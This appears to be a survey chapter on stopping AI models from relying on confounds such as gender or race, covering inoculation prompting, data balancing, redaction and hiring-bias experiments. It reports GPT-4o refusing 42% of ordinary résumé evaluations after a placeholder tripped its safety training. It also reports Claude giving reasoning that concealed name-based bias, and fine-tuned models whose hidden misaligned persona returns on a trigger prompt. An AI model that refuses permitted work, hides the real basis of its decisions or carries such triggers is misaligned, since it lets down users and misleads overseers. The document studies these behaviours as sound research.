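They used a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of Toma City, whose residents belong to four groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one job opening and four applicants, one from each group. The jobs, which include doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor, fall into four classes according to whether people associate them with warmth, competence, both or neither. The player picks an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it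 did. Unknown to the player, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

The researchers measured how far each group ended up in particular classes of job:

stratification = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs

Entropy is 2 if a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if split equally between two, and 0 if all in one. Stratification therefore runs from 0 to 2. Fair random choices score 0.25, because chance spreads a small number of hires unevenly.

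| Player | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Fair random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models generally stratified more than their predecessors, even though they tend to do better on standard bias tests. The groups mostly ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, so the names alone can't explain the pattern. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) gives the example of a player who sees a Tufa fail as a doctor and avoids hiring another. Since nine in ten hires succeed, the reverse must be more common. A Tufa doctor does well, so the player keeps hiring Tufa doctors and never learns that the other groups are just as good.

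Always hiring Tufa doctors doesn't lower a model's expected score, because every applicant is equally likely to succeed. The group is also the only thing the model knows about an applicant, so any pattern it looks for has to involve the group. In a similar game about resettling refugees, most models stratified less when Wu and colleagues added each person's age and education. The game therefore shows that models settle on a group too readily, but they would probably do so less if they had full applications.

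The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour in words. They added "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions, told the model that it valued equality and fairness, or described the city as one that values diversity. These changes sometimes helped, but much less than a fourth, which altered the scoring. The mayor now paid a bonus for each hire:

bonus = 1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of job)

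The first Tufa hired in a class of jobs earns a bonus of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, so hiring from another group soon becomes more rewarding. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini distributed the jobs more evenly than random choice would have.

The bonus makes the model consider group membership, which is the opposite of telling it to ignore the signal. It also relies on the assumption that the groups are equally able. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if success rates really differ, for example because of education, enforcing variety can reduce the number of successful hires.

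### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

A developer who controls the training can use instructions differently. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked on the same idea at the same time, and both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*. The method has four steps:

1. Identify the unwanted behaviour that the training examples would teach.
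2. Write several instructions that ask for this behaviour, try them on the untrained model, and choose one that produces it strongly.
3. Add the instruction to the training prompts, leave the answers unchanged, and fine-tune the model.
4. Leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the resulting model answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

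The proposed explanation is that training changes a model only as much as necessary. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training answers more probable. If the instruction already makes Spanish probable, the weights need little adjustment to produce Spanish but still have to change to produce capitals. Tan and colleagues tested this by first training a Qwen model to answer in capitals when given the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish when given "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. This is good evidence that a prompt has to evoke the behaviour to suppress it.

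Wichers and colleagues express the idea as a rough formula for how much a trait increases in ordinary use, without the instruction:

increase = k × (level in the training answers − level the instruction already produces)

Here k is the share of the learning that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model shows a trait at a level of 10 out of 100, the training answers show it at 90, and the instruction alone raises the model's level to 80. If k is 1, inoculated training raises the trait by 90 − 80 = 10 points, from 10 to 20. Ordinary training would raise it to 90.

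The same formula predicts when the method will block something useful. In one test, the training answers were both empathetic and playful, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the empathy. But asking a model to be playful also makes it more empathetic, so the inoculation kept it from learning either trait. The researchers were able to keep playfulness while blocking brevity. Like erasing directions, the method works poorly when the confound and the intended signal are closely related.

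### The restaurant reviews

Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on a confound. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate how positive restaurant reviews were, from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. Each review came with a list of its topics, which made the pattern easier to spot. They reversed the pattern in the test data, so a model relying on ambiance would do badly.

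They compared several treatments:

- Ordinary training on the confounded reviews.
- Ordinary training, followed by a reminder at test time that scores run from 0 to 4 "regardless of category".
- Training with one of six inoculation prompts, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews".
- Training with a similar prompt about the wrong concept, either food or shoe size.
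- Training on reviews without the confound.

The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the confound. Even the worst one did substantially better than the reminder at test time, which made only a small difference after ordinary training. So on this task, changing the training prompt was much more effective than asking a model to ignore a confound it had already learned to use.

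Prompts about food or shoe size did much worse than those about ambiance, which shows that the benefit didn't come just from adding a sentence. In a separate experiment, the researchers made food the confound and left out the list of topics. Inoculation with prompts about food worked there.

They also checked whether one can pick a good prompt before training. They gave each prompt to the untrained model and measured how much better it did on reviews that followed the pattern than on reviews that reversed it. A large difference means the prompt makes the model rely on ambiance. This difference correlated at 0.90 with accuracy after training, but the figure includes neutral and irrelevant prompts, so part of it reflects the easy distinction between prompts that mention ambiance and prompts that don't. In three other tasks the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. In a fifth case the check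 failed because the untrained model didn't follow the instructions at all.

The check also needs reviews that reverse the pattern, and someone who has only an ambiguous set, like the one with male professors and female nurses, has no such examples. A more basic problem is that if a training prompt stated that all the women in that set are nurses and all the men are professors, the model could predict every label from gender alone and would have little reason to learn anything about the work described. In the review data, a mention of ambiance narrows the score to two or three possibilities, so the model still has to read the review to get the exact number. Inoculation therefore seems best suited to data in which the confound only partly determines the label.

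### How exactly one must name the confound

A developer can't inoculate against a confound that nobody has noticed, and Wichers and colleagues list this as the method's first limitation. SHIFT, by contrast, provides a list of features in which an inspector might discover such a confound.

Even when a behaviour is known, it can be hard to find the right words to describe it. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praises the user, agrees and works through the solution. The user is always right in the training data, so the model also learns to agree with users who are wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked as an inoculation, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective, and nobody has convincingly explained why.

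In the same experiment, prompts that told the model to praise the user reduced its praise but didn't stop it from agreeing with wrong answers, which was the behaviour the researchers cared about. The inoculation had worked only on the behaviour they named. Similarly, a résumé screener inoculated against "gender" could still base its decisions on membership of a women's chess club.

The untrained model may also refuse to do what the prompt asks. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to evoke harmful advice often failed to do so, perhaps because the model rejected harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings, which told the model to play a villainous adviser, produced more harmful advice.

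### When the behaviour comes back

The main criticism since then is that inoculation can hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that mixed 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this largely suppressed the persona, as long as the prompt contained no system instruction.

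When the researchers put the training instruction back, nearly all the answers were "Hitler". The persona also returned at substantial rates with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger. Training on answers the model had written itself also helped in some cases. In one experiment with GPT-4.1, it stopped similar and opposite prompts from triggering misbehaviour, though the exact training prompt still triggered it in 11.6% of answers. It didn't help Qwen3-32B in the same way.

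This matters for confounds because the two uses of instructions could conflict. An employer who receives a model inoculated against gender might add "ignore the applicant's gender", which is worded like the training prompt but means the opposite. The restaurant experiment is mildly reassuring, because telling the inoculated models to score reviews "regardless of category" slightly improved their accuracy in most cases. But telling them that ambiance means a higher score made them rely on it more than a model trained without inoculation did.

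*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) notes another criticism, that part of the effect comes from training with any fixed prompt and then removing it. This can't be the whole effect, because the prompts about shoe size did so badly. Tan and colleagues also tried a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour, and it had no protective effect.

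Anthropic used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, so a way to keep users from reversing it would be valuable. Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with an invented token that they delete before release, so that nobody can type it. They tested this on a Qwen model fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 32% of the time after inoculation in English, and 0.1% of the time after inoculation with the invented token. But an invented token isn't enough by itself. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model trained with a special quarantine token became more misaligned when prompts merely mentioned a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation.

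Africa and Holmes's method failed on sycophancy. An English inoculation prompt reduced the share of wrong answers that Qwen endorsed from 29.8% to 17.7%, but the token reduced it only to 27.4%. The method is also much less simple than writing one sentence. To teach the model what the token means, Africa and Holmes needed about a thousand pairs of answers to the same requests, one with the unwanted trait and one without, and clean examples made up half of the fine-tuning data. A developer who can produce that many clean answers could also use them to correct the training data directly.

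## Balancing, rewriting and redacting the training data

A developer who has some examples that break the unwanted pattern can make them count for more during training. Suppose a training set of 1,000 biographies contains 500 male professors, 100 female professors, 25 male nurses and 375 female nurses. A rule that calls every man a professor and every woman a nurse gets 875 of the biographies right, so ordinary training is likely to produce something close to that rule.

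### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by a number that depends on the example's group. To make the four groups count equally, the developer uses

weight = all examples / (number of groups × examples in this group)

For the male nurses this is 1,000 / (4 × 25) = 10. Subsampling achieves the same balance by randomly discarding examples until every group is the same size as the smallest.

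| Group | Biographies | Weight | Total weight | Kept by subsampling | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 25 | 475 |
| Female professors | 100 | 2.5 | 250 | 25 | 75 |
| Male nurses | 25 | 10 | 250 | 25 | 0 |
| Female nurses | 375 | 0.67 | 250 | 25 | 350 |
| All | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

With either method, the gender rule does no better than chance. Subsampling throws away 90% of the data. Reweighting keeps everything, but it can't add information about male nurses. A quarter of the training signal now comes from 25 people, and one mislabelled male nurse does as much damage as 20 mislabelled male professors. Survey statisticians estimate this loss of information by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / 3,417, so for estimating an average, the weighted set is worth about 293 equally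 weighted examples.

Weighting also has little effect on a model large enough to memorise its training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says that such models may memorise the examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. Here, a model could predict from gender and memorise the 125 exceptions. Once its loss on them is near zero, multiplying that loss by 10 changes almost nothing. After subsampling, the gender rule is wrong for 50 of the 100 biographies, so a model would have to memorise half the data to keep using it. This is a reason to prefer subsampling for large models, even though it discards data.

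Giving the four groups equal total weight also raises the share of nurses from 40% to 50%, which can make the classifier predict "nurse" too often. The developer can avoid this by giving each group the total weight it would have if gender and profession were unrelated. Men make up 52.5% of the 1,000 people, so 210 of the 400 nurses would be men, and each of the 25 actual male nurses gets a weight of 210/25 = 8.4.

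Balancing doesn't always make the data more realistic. The same survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that sampling introduces, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Balancing the signatures corrects a mistake in data collection, but balancing the backgrounds deliberately makes the data less realistic, and the classifier loses a clue that would have helped with most real pictures. In both cases the feature itself stays in the data, which is why balancing suits words that a model needs, such as "not".

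### Training for the worst group

The weights in the table depend only on the size of each group, but a small group can be easy and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights according to the model's current errors. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, to which the male nurses contribute 2.5% of the cases. Group DRO looks for the model parameters θ that solve

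min over θ of [ max over groups g of L_g(θ) ]

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. In practice, training approaches this gradually:

1. Give every group the same weight q.
2. Measure the average loss on each group.
3. Multiply each group's q by e^(η × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, and return to step 2.

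The constant η controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for male professors and for female nurses, 0.5 for female professors and 1.2 for male nurses. With η at 1, far higher than normal, a single round moves the weights from 0.25 each to 0.15 for male professors and for female nurses, 0.23 for female professors and 0.46 for male nurses. As the model improves on male nurses, their loss falls and their weight grows more slowly.

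Group DRO can focus on the wrong group when labels are wrong. If many of the female professors were mislabelled, their loss would stay high even if the model learned the right pattern, and group DRO would keep training the model to fit the errors. Memorisation is also a problem, because a model that has memorised every training example has almost no loss in any group, which leaves no worst group to improve. Developers therefore limit how closely the model can fit the training data, or stop training early. To decide when to stop, they need to measure worst-group accuracy on a separate set of examples whose groups are known.

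### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on gender may still have learned to recognise the work described. If so, the fault lies in how its final step weighs the two signals, and the developer can replace that step alone:

1. Train the whole classifier on the original data.
2. Freeze everything except the final step.
3. Train a new final step on a small balanced set, preferably of examples that the classifier hasn't seen.

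Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the text describes a nurse's work and −1 if it describes a professor's, and the second is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The original final step adds the first number to twice the second and outputs "nurse" if the result is positive. A male nurse gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier misclassifies him as a professor. In balanced data, the second number doesn't help predict the profession, so training on that data shifts the weight to the first.

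This takes much less data than retraining the whole model, since the final step for a model like Pythia-70M has only about 500 numbers to adjust, compared with 70 million in the model. Marks and colleagues trained only the final step of their classifiers on balanced biographies, and the classifiers did well, but the underlying language models had never trained on the confounded biographies. Training on confounded data can make the earlier layers discard the intended signal, and a new final step can't recover it.

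### What to have in advance, and the empty group

All these methods require naming the confound, and so do the two that change the text itself, one by replacing the words that reveal the confound and the other by deleting them. The methods differ in what else they require.

| Method | Label for the confound | Examples that break the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or subsampling | on every training example | some in every group |
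| Group DRO | on every training example | some in every group |
| Last-layer retraining | on the small balanced set | a few from every group |
| Swapping words | none, but a list of word pairs | none, because swapping creates them |
| Deleting words | none, but a list of words | none |

As the right-hand column shows, reweighting, subsampling, group DRO and last-layer retraining can't be used on the ambiguous set, in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. With 100 of each, the weight for a male nurse would be 200 / (4 × 0), which is undefined. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no data. Group DRO can only select the worst group from the two in the data, and predicting profession from gender is perfectly accurate on both. Last-layer retraining needs a balanced set, and there isn't one. The developer has to find biographies of male nurses and female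 professors or create them by rewriting the existing ones.

### Swapping the words

Counterfactual data augmentation creates training examples by swapping gendered words. In a set of biographies labeled by profession, a program replaces each word on a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "husband" and "wife", with its partner. It leaves the profession label unchanged, so a biography of a female nurse becomes one of a male nurse.

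The developer can then add the altered copies to the originals, train on the copies alone, or swap each biography with some probability instead of duplicating it. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) reviews all three variants. In the ambiguous set, adding the copies gives 100 biographies in each of the four groups, and swapping with a probability of one half gives about 50 in each. Training on the copies alone would make every professor a woman and every nurse a man, which only reverses the confound.

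Even the four equal groups are balanced only for the words on the list. If several of the nurses attended a women's college and the list doesn't cover colleges, the altered copies will describe men who attended one. The college will still appear only with nurses, in both the originals and the copies, so a classifier can still use it to identify nurses.

A plain word list also makes mistakes. "Her" can correspond to either "his" or "him", so a program that always picks "him" turns "her patients" into "him patients". If the list leaves out first names, the program keeps the name Nancy Lee but calls her "he". "She returned to work after giving birth" becomes a sentence about a man giving birth, and "the first woman to lead the department" becomes "the first man", which is probably false. The worst errors change the intended signal. Swapping "women's health" for "men's health" in a nurse's biography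 changes the job it describes, but the label stays the same. In languages such as Spanish, articles and adjectives must change with the noun, and researchers have built separate methods for that.

Parihar and colleagues are mainly concerned with what such text does to a language model. Fine-tuning on it shifts the model's expectations about which words follow which, away from the ordinary text it first learned from, and the model gets worse at producing language. Their alternative, Context-CDA, has four steps:

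1. Swap the gendered words in the usual way.
2. Have a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrase each result with more context.
3. Measure how uncertain the smaller model, the one to be corrected, is about the meaning of each new sentence, and discard the most uncertain share, for example 30%.
4. Fine-tune the smaller model on the rest.

For the third step they use semantic entropy. The method generates several rephrasings of a sentence, puts those that imply each other into one group, and adds up the probabilities within each group. If this leaves k meanings with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, then

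semantic entropy ≈ −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

A sentence with a single certain meaning scores 0. Two equally likely meanings give 0.69 and four give 1.39.

Parihar and colleagues applied the method to news commentary and tested it on five small models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. One of their benchmarks, StereoSet, measures how often a model rates a stereotypical statement as more likely than one that contradicts the stereotype. An unbiased model would score 50%. StereoSet also checks language ability by measuring how often the model rates a meaningful statement as more likely than a meaningless one. The researchers report that Context-CDA reduced bias more than plain swapping did and preserved the models' language ability, and that the filter helped further.

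This is a sensible way to repair the grammar, but the larger model has its own stereotypes and may well add different details to a sentence about a man than to one about a woman. The filter could also discard too many of the sentences that matter most, if a small model is worse at processing sentences about male nurses than about female ones.

### Deleting the words

Redaction removes the signs of gender instead of varying them. Someone lists the words that reveal gender, a program deletes them or replaces them with neutral ones ("they" for "she"), and the classifier trains on the redacted text. The same program has to process every document the classifier later receives, because a classifier trained without the word "she" may give unpredictable results when a document contains it.

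On the professors and nurses, this worked as well as SHIFT, but it left enough clues for De-Arteaga and colleagues to guess gender correctly about two-thirds of the time. Words that each reveal little can reveal much more together. If a text contains 25 independent clues that each point to the right gender 55% of the time, the majority of them will be right about 69% of the time. With 101 such clues, the figure is 84%. Real clues overlap, so they add up more slowly, but someone who checks each word separately can still badly underestimate what the whole text reveals.

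Employers who use a ready-made language model can redact the résumés they give it, though not its training data. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested what information remains after such redaction. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each of 100 job descriptions in Singapore, covering 20 occupations. The résumés had no names or other explicit signs of gender or ethnicity, and each had a minor weakness so that its score could rise as well as fall.

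They then added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. One version might mention Mandarin and building custom PCs, another Malay and volunteering at a mosque. This made 4,000 résumés, plus the 100 originals without the section. Within each job, the qualifications were identical.

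The tested models could identify the groups almost perfectly. On the F1 scale, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, they scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. For Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also removed the markers one category at a time. Its ethnicity score started at 0.972 and hardly changed until they removed languages, when it fell to 0.130. Hobbies and activities revealed gender. Because languages were the last category removed, the test shows that they are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that volunteering at a mosque would reveal nothing without them.

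Tan, Khoo and colleagues had 18 models judge the résumés in two ways. In one, a model chose between a résumé with markers and the original without them, or called a tie. In the other, it scored all 41 résumés for a job from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score. The models favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The differences between ethnic groups were larger than those between men and women within a group. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict didn't reliably reduce the disparities and sometimes made them worse.

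The near-perfect recovery is probably a worst case. The researchers deliberately chose common stereotypes, and all the markers on a résumé pointed to the same group, whereas a real applicant might list both baking and martial arts. An employer could delete the whole section, which would have removed every marker in this experiment. But the employer may need to know which languages an applicant speaks, and a robotics club could be relevant to an engineering job.

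Deleting that section wouldn't help if descriptions of the work itself differ by gender. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, found that they do when language models write the résumés. Antipov (2026) describes the study in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, written for the Russian site SecurityLab. Six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the United States, with only the applicant's gender varying. The women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the applicant's gender from the wording with 81% accuracy.

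That figure is higher than the one for real biographies, but the two aren't directly comparable. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the higher figure describes model-generated text and doesn't measure how well an employer could identify the gender of real applicants. The models had to invent much of the content, and the differences shrank when the researchers supplied details of education and experience. The result applies most directly to applicants who let a model write for them and developers who use one to write training data. It is also the reason to be wary of the rephrasing step in Context-CDA.

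The models then assessed the applicants. In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, female applicants scored about 2.7% lower than men and were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass a simulated first screening. Where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same margin. Across all occupations, these score differences nearly cancelled out. When the models were given the applicant's gender, they recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

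Part of the gap came from the stated gender and part from the wording. The models judged the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. Redaction can block the effect of stated gender but not that of wording. Instructions didn't solve the problem either. Asking for neutrality changed little, and asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). These were all controlled experiments in English, with no real employers or applicants.

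Redaction is still worth doing where the removed words have no bearing on the job. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* concludes from its own experiments that masking demographic details can reduce unfair treatment, but that employers must keep monitoring the outcomes for each group. That monitoring requires a record of the attributes hidden from the model.

### Balancing on several attributes at once

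Balancing avoids the problem of leftover clues, at least for the attribute in question. If half of the nurses and half of the professors are men, then no clue to gender helps to predict the profession merely by revealing gender. But an employer will usually care about more than gender, and full balance requires examples of every combination. The number of combinations, or cells, is the number of labels multiplied by the number of values of each attribute. The *Bias in Bios* dataset has 397,340 biographies and 28 occupations. The other attributes here are hypothetical, since the dataset doesn't record them:

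| Attributes to balance | Cells | Average biographies per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 values) | 56 | 7,095 |
| and ethnicity (4) | 224 | 1,774 |
| and age band (5) | 1,120 | 355 |
| and disability (2) | 2,240 | 177 |
| and US state (50) | 112,000 | 3.5 |

The averages understate the problem, because real cells vary widely in size. Suppose that 10% of nurses are men, 5% belong to a particular ethnic minority and 4% are over 65, and that these traits are unrelated. Then only one nurse in 5,000 fits all three descriptions, and finding 100 of them would take about 500,000 nurses, more than there are people in the whole dataset. Subsampling would cut all the other cells down to the size of this one, and reweighting would give a handful of people enormous weights.

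Balancing each attribute separately takes much less work, but it can leave the confound intact. For example, a dataset might contain 50 white men and 50 Black women who are professors, and 50 Black men and 50 white women who are nurses. Each profession is half male and half Black, so neither gender nor race alone predicts profession, but the two together predict it perfectly.

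## The methods tested against each other

An employer using a ready-made language model can tell it to ignore applicants' race and gender, hide that information from it, or, if the model is open, edit its activations. In June 2025, Karvonen and Marks tested instructions and editing on the same hiring task and found that editing was much more reliable.

### Instructions and editing in a hiring task

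The models read 111 real résumés from IT workers, with only the name and pronouns changed so that each seemed to come from a Black or White man or woman, and decided whether to interview each candidate. Bias was measured as the difference between two groups' interview rates on the same résumés. For example, if a model would interview 50 of 100 candidates under White names and 61 of the same 100 under Black names, the gap is 11 percentage points.

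Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a reminder that discrimination by race or gender is illegal
- a strongly worded demand that demographic details play no part, which also rules out favouring disadvantaged groups
- advice to check for hidden assumptions about what the job requires
- a long statement on fairness in hiring, which warns against favouring any group

When the prompt gave no details about the employer, the gaps averaged about two points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, an open model. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no".

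Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Across all the tests, average gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, employer and instruction produced up to 15. Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict from a model's internal features which instructions would fail, but got inconsistent results.

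Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the passages from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged this, left gaps of similar size. Details about Palantir, for a job in Texas, produced gaps in the same direction. The experiment doesn't explain why the models favour these candidates.

The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained to reason step by step, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the name on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention this for any of them.

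In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because skills from a government career were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because that career was in government. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a reviewer would have to compare the two applications to see the bias.

### The college test and the effects of editing

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that had no names but included a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They paired two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with two mostly White colleges in the same cities and of broadly similar academic standing, Georgetown and Emory. When the prompt included the details about Meta, the open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, so hiding names alone would not have made the process neutral.

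Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges differ in more than race. They found a race direction using names in unrelated artificial scenarios, and the gap shrank when they edited that direction out. This is their best evidence that the models were inferring race. It makes prestige or location a less likely explanation, though the direction could still carry some information about them.

Editing was tested on four open models, using the affine method that moves each activation to the midpoint between the groups. The anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompts, so the experiment compared instructions alone with instructions plus editing. Editing usually brought the gaps between groups below 1 point, and always below 2.5, in every employer setting and in the college test. The models lost little general knowledge, except for Gemma-3 12B, which lost more.

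Editing also changed how many candidates the models accepted overall:

| Model | Simple prompt, before and after | Realistic prompt, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the right-hand column mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the rise of 13.5 points for Gemma-3 12B. If editing had raised every group to the level of the most favoured one, the average would have risen by half the race gap plus half the gender gap. Even if both gaps had been 12 points, the average would have risen by only 12. The edit must therefore have made this model more lenient in general. An employer would need to check for such a shift, because a model can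 treat two groups equally and still accept too many people from both.

The experiment covered only two races and two genders. It left out detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would normally provide, and tested only one step of the hiring process. It also can't show whether editing would work on Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### Newer models and hidden names

All the models in that experiment are now out of date, so the size of their gaps is weak evidence about current ones. The résumé study published in November 2026 included GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and instructing the models to be neutral changed little. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared giving an instruction with hiding names, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four older models.

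They converted 60 American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, into the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato, for two jobs. The models scored every candidate from 1 to 10 under three conditions: with the name visible, with the name visible and an instruction to ignore it, and with the name replaced by a placeholder.

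With the name visible and no instruction, women scored 0.162 points higher than men with the same résumé. The gap is small compared with the spread of candidates' scores, which had a standard deviation of about 1.3 to 1.7 in each model, but it could determine which of two similar applicants is chosen. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though men hold most senior positions in Japanese companies.

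The instruction told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer one from the other. The gap fell only to 0.137 points, and the instruction had no significant effect in a statistical model of the scores. At the most favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, it would have removed about 0.07 points, less than half the gap. The effect seemed to vary by model, with the bias shrinking somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 and growing in Llama 3.3 70B. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might work better.

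Hiding the name removed nearly all of the gap, but the design guaranteed this as long as the filter worked. Without the name, the man's and the woman's prompts are identical, so any remaining difference is noise. The experiment did show that the filter found every name, but it didn't test résumés in which other clues remain. Karvonen and Marks's college test is a better guide to those.

Replacing names with a placeholder marked as private also caused GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the candidates, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety training. Hoffstedde and colleagues therefore had to leave GPT-4o out of that comparison. An employer might avoid these refusals by using a neutral label such as "Candidate 14", but would have to test it.

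### Balancing what the model reads

An instruction leaves the unwanted signal in the prompt and relies on the model not to use it. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much an instruction and a change to the input each help. They studied systems that search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model, which writes an answer from them. If most of the documents take one side of a controversy, the answer tends to take that side too.

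They wrote 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and added documents that were accurate but argued for only one side. At the highest level tested, these made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on each topic in their set of controversial material. A separate model classified every answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the average gave the system's overall lean. They compared four set-ups, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the answers:

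- **No defence.** The model receives the five documents that the search ranks highest.
- **Instruction only.** It receives the same five, with a warning that they may be one-sided and a request to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides.
- **Balancing only.** It receives two documents for, two against and one neutral, with no warning.
- **Both.** It receives the balanced documents and the warning.

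| Added documents | Share | No defence | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| For | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Against | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The instruction alone reduced the lean by between 8% and 44%, and balancing alone by between 59% and 88%. Balancing probably did more because a warning can make a model more cautious about the documents it has, but can't supply the missing arguments. Combining the two methods worked best in all four cases.

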